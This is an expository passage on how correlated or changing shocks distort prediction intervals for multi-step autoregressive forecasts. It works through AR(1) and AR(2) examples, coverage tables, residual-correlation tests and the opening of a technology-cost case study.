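# Forecast intervals several steps ahead: what happens when shocks are correlated or change in size

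## The standard forecast interval and what it assumes

A prediction interval is a range that should contain a future observation with a stated probability. A forecaster might expect inflation of 3% next year, which is the point forecast, and give a 95% interval from 1% to 5%. A manufacturer deciding how much stock to make needs both the point forecast and the interval, because holding too much stock costs money and having too little loses sales.

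Most forecast intervals come from a formula. The analyst fits a model to past data, uses it to derive how large the forecast error should be at each number of steps ahead, and multiplies that size by a constant from the normal distribution. *Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998) calls this the most common method. The formula is correct only if the shock, the unpredictable part of each new observation, meets certain conditions. The two that matter most for forecasts several steps ahead are that shocks at different times are uncorrelated and that their variance is constant.

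### Terms

The horizon, h, is the number of steps ahead being forecast. In yearly data, a forecast made in 2026 for 2030 has a horizon of 4. The forecast error is the actual value minus the forecast.

A shock is the part of a new observation that the model does not predict from the past. It is also called an "innovation", "noise" or an "error term". Analysts can't observe shocks directly, because computing them exactly would require the true model and its true coefficients. They instead use residuals, which are estimates of past shocks calculated from the fitted model. *Chapter 5 Forecasters Toolbox*, a set of course notes, defines a residual as the observed value minus the "fitted value", the model's one-step forecast for that date. Fitted values are often not true forecasts, because the analyst usually estimates the coefficients from the whole series, including observations after that date,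 so residuals tend to make the model look more accurate than it is.

A confidence interval gives a range for a fixed but unknown parameter, such as the long-run mean of a series, while a prediction interval gives a range for a future value, which is itself random. Some textbooks call both confidence intervals. Cryer and Chan's textbook chapter *Forecasting* and Hitchcock's lecture slides *Prediction Limits* both use 35 measurements of a colour property from an industrial process. The estimated mean is 74.3 with a standard error of 1.9, so a 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from about 70.6 to 78.1. The 95% prediction interval for the measurement ten steps ahead is much wider, running from about 62.4 to 86.2. More data would shrink the confidence interval towards a point, but the prediction interval would stay wide because future shocks remain unpredictable however long the record.

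Nominal coverage is the stated share of outcomes that should fall inside the intervals, for example 95%, and actual coverage is the share that does. Under MathWorld's formal definition, an interval must contain the future observation with at least the nominal probability for every parameter value that the model allows. Each interval applies to only one horizon. Chatfield points out that a forecaster who issues twelve monthly 95% intervals should expect a much greater than 5% chance that at least one outcome falls outside its interval. If the twelve failures were independent, the chance would be 46%.

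### How shocks build up into a forecast error

An autoregression, AR(p), predicts a series from its own last p values. The simplest version, AR(1), uses only the latest one. If y measures the distance of the series from its long-run mean, the model is

yₜ = φyₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where φ is a fixed coefficient and εₜ is the shock at time t. With φ = 0.8, four fifths of the present distance from the mean carries over to the next period, and a new shock comes on top.

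At time t the forecaster knows yₜ and expects future shocks to average zero. The one-step forecast is φyₜ, and its error is the single shock εₜ₊₁. For two steps, write the model for time t+2 and substitute for yₜ₊₁:

yₜ₊₂ = φyₜ₊₁ + εₜ₊₂ = φ²yₜ + φεₜ₊₁ + εₜ₊₂

The forecast is φ²yₜ, the part that depends on known data. The error is the remainder, εₜ₊₂ + φεₜ₊₁. Another substitution gives a three-step error of εₜ₊₃ + φεₜ₊₂ + φ²εₜ₊₁, and after h steps

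eₜ(h) = εₜ₊ₕ + φεₜ₊ₕ₋₁ + φ²εₜ₊ₕ₋₂ + … + φʰ⁻¹εₜ₊₁

The newest shock counts in full because it has had no time to fade. The oldest, εₜ₊₁, has faded for h−1 steps.

Other linear models give an error of the same shape with different weights. Let the shock weight ψᵢ be the fraction of a shock that remains in the series i steps after it arrives, so that ψ₀ = 1. Then

eₜ(h) = Σ ψᵢ εₜ₊ₕ₋ᵢ, summed over i = 0, 1, …, h−1

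For the AR(1), ψᵢ = φⁱ. Hitchcock states the general result for all ARIMA models, which combine autoregression with weighted sums of past shocks and, where necessary, describe the changes in a series instead of its level.

A second derivation explains why a better forecast cannot remove this error. In *Forecasting with ARMA Models*, Pollock writes the future value as a weighted sum of all shocks, past and future, and splits the sum at the forecast date. The forecaster can recover the past shocks from the data, and the best forecast gives them their true weights ψₕ, ψₕ₊₁ and so on. Any other weights would increase the expected squared error. The forecaster cannot know the shocks after the forecast date, and these make up the error above. Pollock's argument needs uncorrelated shocks, because if past shocks carried information about future ones, the forecaster could use it to improve the forecast.

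For an AR(p) with coefficients φ₁ to φₚ, the shock weights follow from a recursion:

ψᵢ = φ₁ψᵢ₋₁ + φ₂ψᵢ₋₂ + … + φₚψᵢ₋ₚ

The recursion starts from ψ₀ = 1, with every negative-index weight set to zero. It is the model's equation without the new shocks, since a shock affects later values only through the lagged values on the right-hand side. In *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting*, Wang and Hyndman (2024) prove the equivalent result that the h-step error equals the newest shock plus φ₁ times the error one horizon shorter, φ₂ times the error two horizons shorter, and so on. The relation is exact for a linear autoregression and approximate for a nonlinear one, with a remainder that they bound.

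Lopes (2026) carries out the substitutions for an AR(2) in *AR(2) model h-steps ahead forecasting distributions* and finds the weights 1, φ₁, φ₁² + φ₂ and φ₁³ + 2φ₁φ₂ for the first four steps. Wang and Hyndman simulate an AR(2) with coefficients 0.8 and −0.5, for which the weights are 1, 0.8, 0.14 and −0.288. The last weight is negative, so three steps after an upward shock the series is lower than it would have been without the shock.

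### The variance of the error

The width of the interval depends on the variance of this weighted sum. For the AR(1) with coefficient 0.8, two steps ahead, the ordinary rule for the variance of a sum gives

Var(εₜ₊₂ + 0.8εₜ₊₁) = Var(εₜ₊₂) + 0.64 Var(εₜ₊₁) + 2 × 0.8 × Cov(εₜ₊₂, εₜ₊₁)

where Cov is the covariance, which is zero when the two shocks are uncorrelated. At a general horizon the same rule produces a double sum over pairs of shocks:

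Var[eₜ(h)] = Σᵢ Σⱼ ψᵢ ψⱼ Cov(εₜ₊ₕ₋ᵢ, εₜ₊ₕ₋ⱼ), with i and j each running from 0 to h−1

This identity holds even if the shocks are correlated or their variance changes. Its terms can be arranged in a table with h rows and h columns. Each diagonal cell, where i = j, contains the variance of one shock, and every other cell contains the covariance between two different shocks.

If the shocks are uncorrelated, every cross term is zero and only the diagonal survives:

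Var[eₜ(h)] = Σ ψᵢ² Var(εₜ₊ₕ₋ᵢ)

This still calls for a separate variance at each future date. If the variance is constant, one number, σ², can stand for all of them and move outside the sum:

Var[eₜ(h)] = σ²(ψ₀² + ψ₁² + … + ψₕ₋₁²)

Forecasters make both assumptions so that they can estimate σ² once, from the one-step residuals, and apply it at every horizon. Constant variance simplifies the h diagonal terms. Uncorrelatedness removes the other h(h−1), which is 2 terms out of 4 at a horizon of two and 90 out of 100 at a horizon of ten. Small correlations can therefore matter at long horizons if most of the removed terms have the same sign. The sign of each term depends on the two weights as well as the covariance, so in a model with negative weights, such as the AR(2) above, a positive correlation between two shocks can reduce the variance.

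The standard interval is the point forecast plus or minus a normal multiplier times the square root of the last formula. The textbook section *Prediction intervals*, by Hyndman and Athanasopoulos, gives multipliers of 1.28 for 80% coverage, 1.64 for 90% and 1.96 for 95%. The interval applies only to the value at horizon h. An interval for a total over several future periods requires a separate variance calculation.

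When an assumption fails, the variance ratio is a convenient measure of the effect on the interval. It is the true variance of the forecast error divided by the variance that the formula gives. If the ratio is above 1, the standard interval is too narrow. For normal errors centred on zero, a nominal 95% interval contains about 83% of outcomes when the ratio is 2 and over 99% when it is one half.

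The three remaining assumptions are that the model is right, its parameters are known, and the shocks are normal. Normality affects only the multiplier. The variance formula holds for shocks of any shape with a finite variance, but 1.96 may be the wrong multiplier if large shocks are more common than under the normal distribution, or if upward shocks are larger than downward ones. The blog post *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) lists five sources of forecast error. The formula includes only the random shocks and leaves out error from estimating the coefficients, the choice of the number of lags, and doubt about whether the model was, or will remain, correct.

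### Interval widths in particular models

For an AR(1), the squared weights form a geometric series with the sum

Var[eₜ(h)] = σ²(1 − φ²ʰ)/(1 − φ²)

With φ = 0.8 and σ² = 1, the error variance is 1 at one step, 1 + 0.64 = 1.64 at two, and 1 + 0.64 + 0.41 + 0.26 = 2.31 at four. As the horizon grows, it approaches 1/(1 − 0.64) = 2.78, the variance of the series itself. Far enough ahead, the present value of the series no longer affects the forecast, so the forecast is the mean and the error is the series' usual movement around it. The 95% interval extends 1.96 either side of the forecast at one step, 2.51 at two and 2.98 at four, and never more than 3.27.

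The colour series behaves the same way. Its estimated coefficient is 0.57, its shock variance is 24.8 and its last observed value is 67, well below the mean of 74.3. Hitchcock's forecasts rise towards the mean, from 70.1 at one step (95% interval 60.4 to 79.9) to 71.9 at two steps (60.7 to 83.2) and 74.3 at ten (62.4 to 86.2). The interval widens by about 3 units between the first and second steps, but by only about 1.3 more over the next eight.

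A random walk is the AR(1) with φ = 1. Each value equals the previous one plus a shock, and shocks never fade, so every weight is 1 and the error variance is hσ², which grows without limit as h increases. The interval's width grows with the square root of h, so the interval four steps ahead is twice as wide as the interval one step ahead. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos apply this to the Dow Jones stock index, using the last value, 3830, as the forecast for every later day. The residuals have a standard deviation of 22, which gives a 95% interval from 3787 to 3873 one step ahead and from 3694 to 3966 ten steps ahead.

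Some forecasters have multiplied the one-step variance by h for other models too, because the rule is so simple. Chatfield calls this rule the best known of several "approximate" formulas and warns against it, since it is true only for a random walk. A shock adds less than σ² to the variance at later horizons if it fades, and more if it grows. The table gives the correct error variance for six models, all with a shock variance of 1.

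| Model | h = 1 | h = 2 | h = 4 | h = 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known trend plus shocks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AR(2), coefficients 0.8 and −0.5 | 1 | 1.64 | 1.74 | 1.86 | 1.86 |
| AR(1), coefficient 0.8 | 1 | 1.64 | 2.31 | 2.75 | 2.78 |
| Exponential smoothing, constant 0.3 | 1 | 1.09 | 1.27 | 1.81 | none |
| Random walk | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | none |
| AR(1) in the changes, coefficient 0.5 | 1 | 3.25 | 9.83 | 33.3 | none |

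In the first model, each shock lasts one period, and the interval has the same width at every horizon. Cryer and Chan treat monthly temperatures this way. Their forecast for June 1976 is 68.3°F, with a 95% interval of about 7°F on either side, and the interval would be equally wide for June of a later year.

Exponential smoothing forecasts a series by averaging the latest observation with the previous forecast, where the weight on the latest observation is the smoothing constant, α. In the model for which this method is optimal, a fraction α of each shock stays in the series permanently and the rest disappears after one period. For this model, Chatfield gives the variance of the forecast error h steps ahead as 1 + (h−1)α² times the one-step variance. With α = 0.3, the variance grows without limit, but each further step adds only 9% of what it would add for a random walk.

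The last row describes a series whose changes follow an AR(1), so a rise in one period tends to bring a further, smaller rise in the next. A shock of 1 eventually moves the level by 2. Multiplying the one-step variance by h therefore understates the forecast variance. At ten steps it gives 10 instead of the correct 33.3, and a nominal 95% interval would contain only about 72% of outcomes. For the AR(1) with coefficient 0.8, the same shortcut makes the interval nearly twice as wide as it should be.

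### Why successive forecast errors are correlated even when the shocks are not

Forecasters usually issue a new h-step forecast each period. The errors of successive forecasts are correlated even when every assumption holds, because the forecasts span some of the same periods and their errors therefore include some of the same shocks.

Suppose a series follows the AR(1) with coefficient 0.8, a shock of 3 arrives in period 20, and all other shocks are zero. The four-step forecast for period 20 misses by 3, the one for period 21 by 2.4, the one for period 22 by 1.92 and the one for period 23 by 1.54. The forecaster made all four before period 20 and could not have known of the shock. The forecast for period 24 has an error of zero because the forecaster made it in period 20, when the shock was already visible in the data.

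In general, two h-step forecasts made k periods apart share h−k shocks. If the shocks are uncorrelated with constant variance, the covariance of the two errors is

Cov[eₜ(h), eₜ₊ₖ(h)] = σ²(ψ₀ψₖ + ψ₁ψₖ₊₁ + … + ψₕ₋₁₋ₖψₕ₋₁)

for k smaller than h, and zero from k = h onwards. In the AR(1) example with h = 4, errors of forecasts made one period apart have a correlation of 0.71. At two periods apart it is 0.45, at three 0.22, and at four or more exactly zero. One-step errors share no shocks and are uncorrelated at every distance.

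Statisticians call this pattern a moving average of order h−1, or MA(h−1), meaning a weighted sum of the current shock and the h−1 before it. Wang and Hyndman note that the property is well established for optimal linear forecasts, and they extend it approximately to nonlinear and changing autoregressions. *conformalForecast* (2026) describes an R package that uses the property by fitting an MA(h−1) model to past h-step errors when it calculates new intervals. The overlap also affects which forecasting model to choose. In *Multi-Step Forecast Model Selection*, Hansen (2010) shows that standard selection criteria, which work for one-step forecasts, become biased at longer horizons, and that the size of the bias depends on a variance that includes the correlations between errors.

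This is all consistent with uncorrelated shocks. The correlation of 0.71 is between the errors of two different forecasts, while the double sum for a single forecast contains covariances between shocks, which remain zero. To test the assumption, an analyst should therefore examine one-step residuals, as Chatfield recommends, or h-step errors from forecasts made at least h periods apart. If h-step errors that far apart are correlated, that is evidence against the model or the assumption about its shocks. The standard formula already implies correlation between errors from forecasts made closer together.

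The overlap also makes actual coverage harder to measure. In the example above, the standard 95% interval at four steps extends 2.98 either side of the forecast. The shock of 3 is therefore just enough to cause one miss, and it brings the next three forecasts closer to missing too, so misses tend to come in runs. Only ten of 40 successive four-step forecasts share no shocks with one another, and a forecaster who treats all 40 as independent trials will trust the measured coverage too much.

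## An autoregression with correlated shocks, worked through

Take the AR(1) with coefficient 0.8 again, but suppose that an upward shock in one period tends to bring a smaller upward shock in the next:

yₜ = 0.8yₜ₋₁ + εₜ

εₜ = 0.3εₜ₋₁ + vₜ

The term vₜ is the part of the shock that can't be predicted from earlier shocks, and it is uncorrelated over time. Shocks one step apart have a correlation of 0.3, shocks two steps apart 0.3² = 0.09, and so on, so the assumption of uncorrelated shocks fails. The other assumptions still hold. The shock variance is constant at 1, which makes the variance of vₜ 0.91.

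### When the forecaster knows the coefficient

Suppose first that a forecaster knows the coefficient 0.8 and the shock variance, but believes that the shocks are uncorrelated. The forecast is 0.8ʰyₜ, and the interval comes from the standard formula. One step ahead, the error is a single shock, so the formula is right. Two steps ahead, the error is εₜ₊₂ + 0.8εₜ₊₁, and the cross term no longer vanishes:

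1 + 0.64 + 2 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 2.12

The formula gives 1.64, so the variance ratio is 2.12/1.64 = 1.29.

For longer horizons it is quicker to work recursively. The error at horizon h equals the newest shock plus φ times the error one horizon shorter, so its variance is

Var[e(h)] = 1 + φ² Var[e(h−1)] + 2φ Cov[newest shock, e(h−1)]

With r for the correlation between neighbouring shocks, the covariance is r + φr² + φ²r³ + …, with h−1 terms. This sum approaches r/(1 − φr), which is 0.39 here. Far ahead, the variance stops changing from one horizon to the next. Setting Var[e(h)] equal to Var[e(h−1)] and solving gives the limit

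1/(1 − φ²) × (1 + φr)/(1 − φr)

The first factor, 2.78, is the limit of the standard formula, so the second, 1.24/0.76 = 1.63, is the limiting variance ratio. The table assumes normal shocks and a nominal coverage of 95%.

| Horizon | Formula variance | True variance | Variance ratio | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 95.0% |
| 2 | 1.64 | 2.12 | 1.29 | 91.5% |
| 4 | 2.31 | 3.51 | 1.52 | 88.8% |
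| 10 | 2.75 | 4.46 | 1.62 | 87.6% |
| 20 | 2.78 | 4.53 | 1.63 | 87.5% |

Coverage falls mostly within the first few steps, because the correlation between shocks fades quickly. It does not recover at long horizons, where one outcome in eight falls outside an interval that should miss one in twenty. Stronger correlation would lower coverage much further, to about 75% with r = 0.6, where the ratio would approach 1.48/0.52 = 2.85.

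Negative correlation has the opposite effect. If r is −0.3, an upward shock tends to be followed by a downward one, and the two partly cancel. The two-step variance is then 1.64 − 0.48 = 1.16, a ratio of 0.71. The limiting ratio is 0.76/1.24 = 0.61, at which the nominal 95% interval contains about 98.8% of outcomes. The direction of the effect depends on the sign of the product φr. If φ is −0.8, the effect of each shock reverses direction after one step, so a positive correlation of 0.3 between shocks also produces cancellation, with the same limiting ratio.

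### When the forecaster estimates the coefficient

In practice the forecaster has to estimate the coefficient, and the data cannot single out 0.8 as the answer. Replacing each shock in the second equation by yₜ − 0.8yₜ₋₁ gives

yₜ = 1.1yₜ₋₁ − 0.24yₜ₋₂ + vₜ

Here 1.1 is the sum of 0.8 and 0.3, and 0.24 is their product. A series with coefficient 0.3 and shock correlation 0.8 would have the same equation. Proïa (2013), in *Testing for residual correlation of any order in the autoregressive process*, proves the general result that an AR(p) whose shocks follow an AR(q) is an AR(p+q) with uncorrelated shocks. Correlated shocks in this example are therefore the same as a missing lag, and an analyst who fitted an AR(2) would get valid intervals from the standard formula.

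Suppose the analyst fits an AR(1) instead, by least squares, which chooses the coefficient that makes the sum of squared one-step errors as small as possible. Bercu and Proia (2011), in *A sharp analysis on the asymptotic behavior of the Durbin-Watson statistic*, study exactly this model. They prove that as the series gets longer the estimate converges to

(φ + r)/(1 + φr) = 1.1/1.24 = 0.887

This limit is the first autocorrelation of the series, the correlation between values one period apart. We write ρₕ for the correlation between values h periods apart, so the analyst's coefficient is ρ₁. The variance of the series, γ₀, is 4.53.

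The variance that the analyst states follows from the fitted model. Its shock weights are 1, ρ₁, ρ₁² and so on, and the variance of its one-step residuals is γ₀(1 − ρ₁²). Adding up the squared weights gives

formula variance = γ₀(1 − ρ₁²ʰ)

The true variance follows from the forecast itself. The analyst predicts ρ₁ʰyₜ, so the error is yₜ₊ₕ − ρ₁ʰyₜ. Both terms involve the same series, whose variance is γ₀ and whose covariance at distance h is γ₀ρₕ. The ordinary rule for the variance of a difference gives

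true variance = γ₀(1 + ρ₁²ʰ − 2ρ₁ʰρₕ)

Gonçalves and Ng (2024), in *Imputation of Counterfactual Outcomes when the Errors are Predictable*, derive the same expression for the error left after predicting a correlated series with an AR(1). Subtracting one variance from the other leaves

true variance − formula variance = 2γ₀ρ₁ʰ(ρ₁ʰ − ρₕ)

The bracketed term captures all of the difference between the model and the data. An AR(1) with coefficient ρ₁ implies an autocorrelation of ρ₁ʰ at distance h, while the series has ρₕ. The two are equal at h = 1 because least squares matched them. At h = 4 the fitted model implies 0.62, but the actual autocorrelation is 0.48. The model overstates the persistence of the series, so the forecast stays too close to the last observed value.

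| Horizon | Formula variance | True variance | Variance ratio | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 95.0% |
| 2 | 1.73 | 2.09 | 1.21 | 92.5% |
| 4 | 2.79 | 3.58 | 1.28 | 91.7% |
| 10 | 4.12 | 4.60 | 1.12 | 93.6% |
| 20 | 4.49 | 4.56 | 1.01 | 94.8% |

The ratio now peaks near 1.28 at four steps and then falls back towards 1. Estimating the coefficient removes nearly half of the ratio's excess over 1 at four steps and almost all of it at twenty, even though the analyst still ignores the correlation. The improvement comes almost entirely from wider intervals. At four steps, the stated variance rises from 2.31 to 2.79, while the true error variance is 3.58, slightly higher than the 3.51 when the coefficient is known.

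The gap closes because the series returns to its mean, so the error variance far ahead approaches the variance of the series. The fitted AR(1) gets that variance right, since its residual variance, γ₀(1 − ρ₁²), divided by 1 − ρ₁² equals γ₀. The forecaster who used 0.8 got it wrong, because the known coefficient and shock variance implied a long-run variance of 2.78, while the actual variance of the series was 4.53. Comparing those two numbers would have revealed the mistake without a formal test. If shocks accumulate without limit, as in a random walk, the series has no fixed variance for the error variance to approach, and the error in the interval may not disappear.

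The wrong model harms the point forecast much less than the interval. An AR(2) with the right coefficients would have a four-step error variance of 3.45, only about 4% below the AR(1)'s 3.58. Its interval would also be correct, whereas the AR(1)'s true error variance is 28% larger than the variance used to compute its interval. An analyst who compared the two models only on forecast accuracy might reasonably keep the AR(1) and never notice that its intervals are too narrow.

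At long horizons the AR(1) forecast is slightly worse than always forecasting the mean. At ten steps its true variance is 4.60, against 4.53 for the mean. This happens whenever ρ₁ʰ is more than twice ρₕ, which in this example is from nine steps onwards. Gonçalves and Ng found the same effect in a simulation where they used an AR(1) to predict a series with AR(2) coefficients 1.3 and −0.4. With 50 observations, including the AR(1) term reduced the mean squared error from 0.43 to 0.06 at one step but raised it from 0.44 to 0.48 at ten steps. Estimating a separate coefficient for each horizon would avoid the problem, because the coefficient at horizon h would then be ρₕ instead of ρ₁ʰ.

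### When the fitted model makes the interval too wide

The sign of the error depends on how fast the autocorrelations fade. With ρ₁ positive, the interval is too narrow if ρₕ is below ρ₁ʰ and too wide if it is above. At two steps the comparison reduces to the sign of a single coefficient. If the series is an AR(2) with second coefficient φ₂, then ρ₂ − ρ₁² = φ₂(1 − ρ₁²), and the variance ratio at two steps is

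1 − 2φ₂ρ₁²/(1 + ρ₁²)

In the example above φ₂ is −0.24, which gives 1.21.

An AR(2) with coefficients 0.5 and 0.3 has a first autocorrelation of 0.5/(1 − 0.3) = 0.714, so an analyst who fits an AR(1) to a long series from it will get a coefficient close to that value. The fitted model implies autocorrelations of 0.51 at two steps and 0.36 at three. The actual values are 0.66 and 0.54, because the series also depends on the second lag, which the model omits. The analyst's forecast therefore returns to the mean too quickly. Its errors are still smaller than the formula gives, because the latest observation is more strongly correlated with future values than the fitted model implies. The ratio of the actual error variance to the formula's is 0.80 at two steps, 0.85 at three, 0.88 at four and 0.99 at ten. The nominal 95% interval contains about 97% of outcomes at both two and three steps.

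The version of this series with correlated shocks is equivalent to an AR(1) with coefficient 0.85 and a correlation of −0.35 between neighbouring shocks. Therefore, as when the coefficient is known, the interval is too narrow if the product φr is positive and too wide if it is negative.

The missing lag makes the AR(1)'s two-step interval too wide, and it also makes the forecast less accurate than it could be. The AR(2) with the right coefficients would have a smaller error variance at two steps, so its interval would be narrower than even a correctly calculated interval for the AR(1) forecast.

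### What the last shock says about the next one

The coverage figures so far are averages over all possible forecasting occasions. On any one occasion, the forecaster also knows the latest shock, or at least the residual that estimates it. If shocks are correlated, that residual helps predict the next ones, and the right forecast is no longer φʰyₜ.

For the forecaster who knows the coefficient 0.8, the best one-step forecast is 0.8yₜ + 0.3εₜ, because after a shock εₜ the next shock has an expected value of 0.3εₜ. The shock after that has an expected value of 0.09εₜ. Two steps ahead, the first expected shock is multiplied by 0.8 and the second counts in full, so the forecast should change by (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.09)εₜ = 0.33εₜ. The adjustment is 0.24εₜ at four steps and 0.06εₜ at ten.

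A standard interval that leaves out this adjustment has the wrong centre unless the last shock was zero. Suppose the last shock was 2, which is two standard deviations above zero. The interval one step ahead should be centred 0.6 higher, and the standard interval contains about 92% of outcomes. If the last shock was zero, the standard interval contains about 96%, because its centre is right and the unpredictable part of the next shock has a variance of only 0.91. Overall coverage at one step is still exactly 95%, so an analyst who checked only that figure would not notice that the misses are concentrated after large shocks.

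Gonçalves and Ng calculate how large this effect can be. They study counterfactual outcomes, such as what West German output would have been without reunification in 1990. An analyst predicts the outcome from other variables, and the unexplained part, which corresponds to the shock here, is often correlated over time. The standard prediction ignores the last unexplained value and uses an interval of the same width at every horizon. That interval has the right coverage on average over all possible last values, because its width reflects the full variance of the unexplained part, but its coverage is usually wrong for a given last value.

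In their main analytic example, the unexplained part follows an AR(1) with coefficient 0.8, and its last value is −2.0. The setting they label 0.5 matches their results only if it is the variance of the new, unpredictable component. The last value is then about 1.7 standard deviations from zero, which is unusual but not rare. The centre of the standard forecast is off by 2.26 standard deviations of the remaining error at one step, by 1.41 at two and by 0.59 at five. Nominal 95% intervals have these actual coverages:

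| Horizon | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual coverage, last value −2.0 | 84% | 87% | 90% | 92% | 93% |

The coverage loss shrinks at longer horizons because the effect of the last value is multiplied by 0.8 at each step. With a first-order moving average with coefficient 0.8 in place of the AR(1), coverage is 58% at one step and 95% from two steps onwards, because the correlation in such a process lasts only one period.

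Gonçalves and Ng also simulate the case where the coefficients are estimated, using series of 50 observations. With the last unexplained value fixed at 1.0, the standard 95% interval contained only 41% of outcomes at one step, 63% at two, 88% at five and 94% at ten. A value of 1.0 is extreme in that simulation. It is about 2.7 standard deviations from zero, and a value that far out would occur less than 1% of the time. When that value varied at random, the interval contained 95% of outcomes at each of those horizons.

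The remedy dates from 1962, when Arthur Goldberger showed that the best linear forecast adds a term for the correlation of the errors. With AR(1) errors, the term for a forecast h steps ahead is the last residual times the h-th power of the correlation between successive errors. Gonçalves and Ng propose a simple version that estimates both from the ordinary least squares residuals. In the simulation above, it restored coverage to 95% at one and two steps. It also cut the forecast's mean squared error at one step from 0.14 to 0.05. The gain was smaller at two steps, where the error fell to 0.08, and had disappeared by ten steps.

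The correction can be small even when residuals are correlated, because the last residual may be small. In the reunification example, the last residual was 1.03, and the correction changed the predicted growth figure for 1991 from −1.72 to −1.54. When the model described the level of output instead of its growth, the residuals had a correlation of 0.72, but the last one was only 0.025, compared with a value of 9.26 for the variable itself, so the correction made no appreciable difference.

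### Testing the residuals

The simplest check for correlated shocks is to calculate the correlation between each one-step residual and the one before it, and see whether it lies outside the band ±1.96/√n, where n is the number of observations. The usual formal test combines the correlations at several distances, or lags. If cₖ is the correlation between residuals k periods apart, the Ljung–Box statistic is

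Q = n(n+2) Σ cₖ²/(n−k), summed over k = 1, …, m

*Portmanteau Goodness-of-Fit Tests* (Grigoletto and Lisi, 2026) reviews the history of such tests. Greta Ljung and George Box proposed this version in 1978 to improve the accuracy of an earlier test by Box and David Pierce, which multiplied the sum of squared correlations by n. If the model is right, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution. Its degrees of freedom equal the number of lags, m, minus the number of fitted autoregressive and moving-average coefficients. The analyst rejects the model if Q is above the 95th percentile of this distribution.

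The test has to detect a correlation weaker than the 0.3 between shocks, because least squares has already absorbed part of the dependence into the coefficient. Bercu and Proia prove that the correlation between neighbouring residuals approaches φr times the fitted coefficient, which here is 0.24 × 0.887 = 0.21. The Durbin–Watson statistic, an older measure that is close to 2 for uncorrelated residuals, therefore approaches 1.57 instead of the 1.40 that a correlation of 0.3 would give.

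With 50 observations the band is ±0.28, so a typical residual correlation of 0.21 lies inside it. Bercu and Proia's large-sample distribution implies that the correlation would fall outside the band about 30% of the time with 50 observations, 58% with 100 and 89% with 200. An analyst with 50 observations would therefore usually find no evidence against an AR(1), even though the true four-step variance is 28% larger than the model implies.

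A Ljung–Box test with ten lags does no better. If the AR(1) were right, the test statistic Q would average about 9, and the 5% threshold is 16.9. With 50 observations, the correlations in this example raise the average only to about 12. Nearly all of the increase comes from the first lag, and the other nine mostly add noise. The documentation of Pastas, a software package for groundwater series, warns of this loss of power when analysts test many lags in a short series. The suggested limits it reports range from a quarter of the number of observations down to a twentieth.

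The test is also unreliable with very few lags. The chi-squared approximation treats each residual correlation as having a standard deviation of about 1/√n, apart from the adjustment for fitted coefficients. This is too large at the first lag. For an AR(1) with uncorrelated shocks, Bercu and Proia show that the standard deviation there is |φ|/√n, because fitting the model pulls the correlation between neighbouring residuals towards zero. In simulations reported in *Diagnostic Checking in Multivariate ARMA Models With Dependent Errors* (2024), the standard tests rejected correct models at a rate very far from 5% when the number of lags was small. When the number of lags does not exceed the number of fitted coefficients, no degrees of freedom are left and the test cannot be used.

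The choice of lags is therefore a compromise. Hyndman (2014), in *Thoughts on the Ljung-Box test*, recommends ten lags for non-seasonal data, and fewer for very short series. He simulated uncorrelated series and counted how often the test wrongly found correlation at the 5% level. With ten lags, the rate was about 6.5% for 50 observations and 6% for 100. With 20 observations, the results were reasonable only up to about five lags. The simulation did not use residuals from a fitted model, so it leaves out the distortion that fitting causes. For seasonal data he recommends at least two full seasons of lags, since correlation often remains at the same month or quarter of earlier years. Grigoletto and Lisi extend the test to any set of lags an analyst chooses, such as the first few plus several daily and weekly ones, while keeping a single known error rate.

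The Breusch–Godfrey test handles autoregressions better than the Ljung–Box test. It regresses the residuals on the model's own predictors and on earlier residuals. If the earlier residuals help explain the current ones, the shocks are correlated. Including the predictors accounts for the part of the correlation that the fitted coefficient has absorbed. Uyanto (2020), in *Power Comparisons of Five Most Commonly Used Autocorrelation Tests*, simulated an autoregression with coefficient −0.7 and correlated shocks. With 100 observations and a shock correlation of 0.4, the Breusch–Godfrey test detected the correlation in 69% of the simulated series and the Ljung–Box test in 4%.

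The comparison puts Ljung–Box at a disadvantage, because Uyanto used a single lag and made no adjustment for the fitted coefficient, but it still shows a real weakness. With 200 observations, Ljung–Box detected the correlation in 21% of series when the shock correlation was 0.4 but in only 7% when it was 0.6. The Breusch–Godfrey test detected the stronger correlation in 99% of series. Bercu and Proia's result explains why Ljung–Box did worse at 0.6, because it shows that more strongly correlated shocks can leave neighbouring residuals less correlated. With a coefficient of −0.7, the correlation between neighbouring residuals is 0.12 when the shock correlation is 0.4 and 0.07 when it is 0.6, and it would be exactly zero at 0.7.

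Proïa proposes another test, designed for autoregressions, which in his simulations clearly outperformed Ljung–Box and seemed to outperform Breusch–Godfrey in short series. He also suggests choosing the number of lags by taking the smallest model that the test does not reject. In this section's example, with a long enough series, the analyst would reject the AR(1) and accept the AR(2), whose intervals are right.

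By contrast, Hyndman points out that with a long enough series the residuals of any model will fail the test, since no model is exactly true, and that the useful question is whether the analyst can find a better one. A rejection also gives little information about the size of the error in the interval. The analyst can calculate that size directly from the formula for the variance gap, by comparing the autocorrelations of the data with those that the fitted model implies at the horizons that matter for the forecast.

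This comparison is also imprecise for short series, because the estimated autocorrelations are uncertain. With 50 observations, Bercu and Proia's large-sample results give the fitted coefficient of 0.887 a standard error of about 0.05. The standard formula also leaves out this uncertainty. Chatfield considers it usually minor compared with uncertainty about the model, but warns that it can matter in series of fewer than about 50 observations, especially for models with many coefficients and forecasts far ahead.

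## Technology costs: 53 price histories forecast up to 20 years ahead

Technology costs have no long-run mean. If the price of solar modules falls less than usual in one year, later prices tend to be higher, because the next fall starts from a higher level. Shocks therefore accumulate, as in a random walk. For the fitted AR(1), the return to the mean closed the gap between the true and stated variance at long horizons, but that does not happen here.

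Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, compared a formula for the size of forecast errors with the errors that forecasters would have made. They collected yearly costs or prices for 66 technologies, mostly from a database at the Santa Fe Institute, and kept the 53 with a statistically significant fall. Many are chemicals whose records stop around 1970, because they come from a book published in 1972. The others include transistors, beer, wind turbines and DNA sequencing. The records are between 8 and 79 years long, and costs fell by from about 1% a year for carbon black to 57% a year for DNA sequencing.

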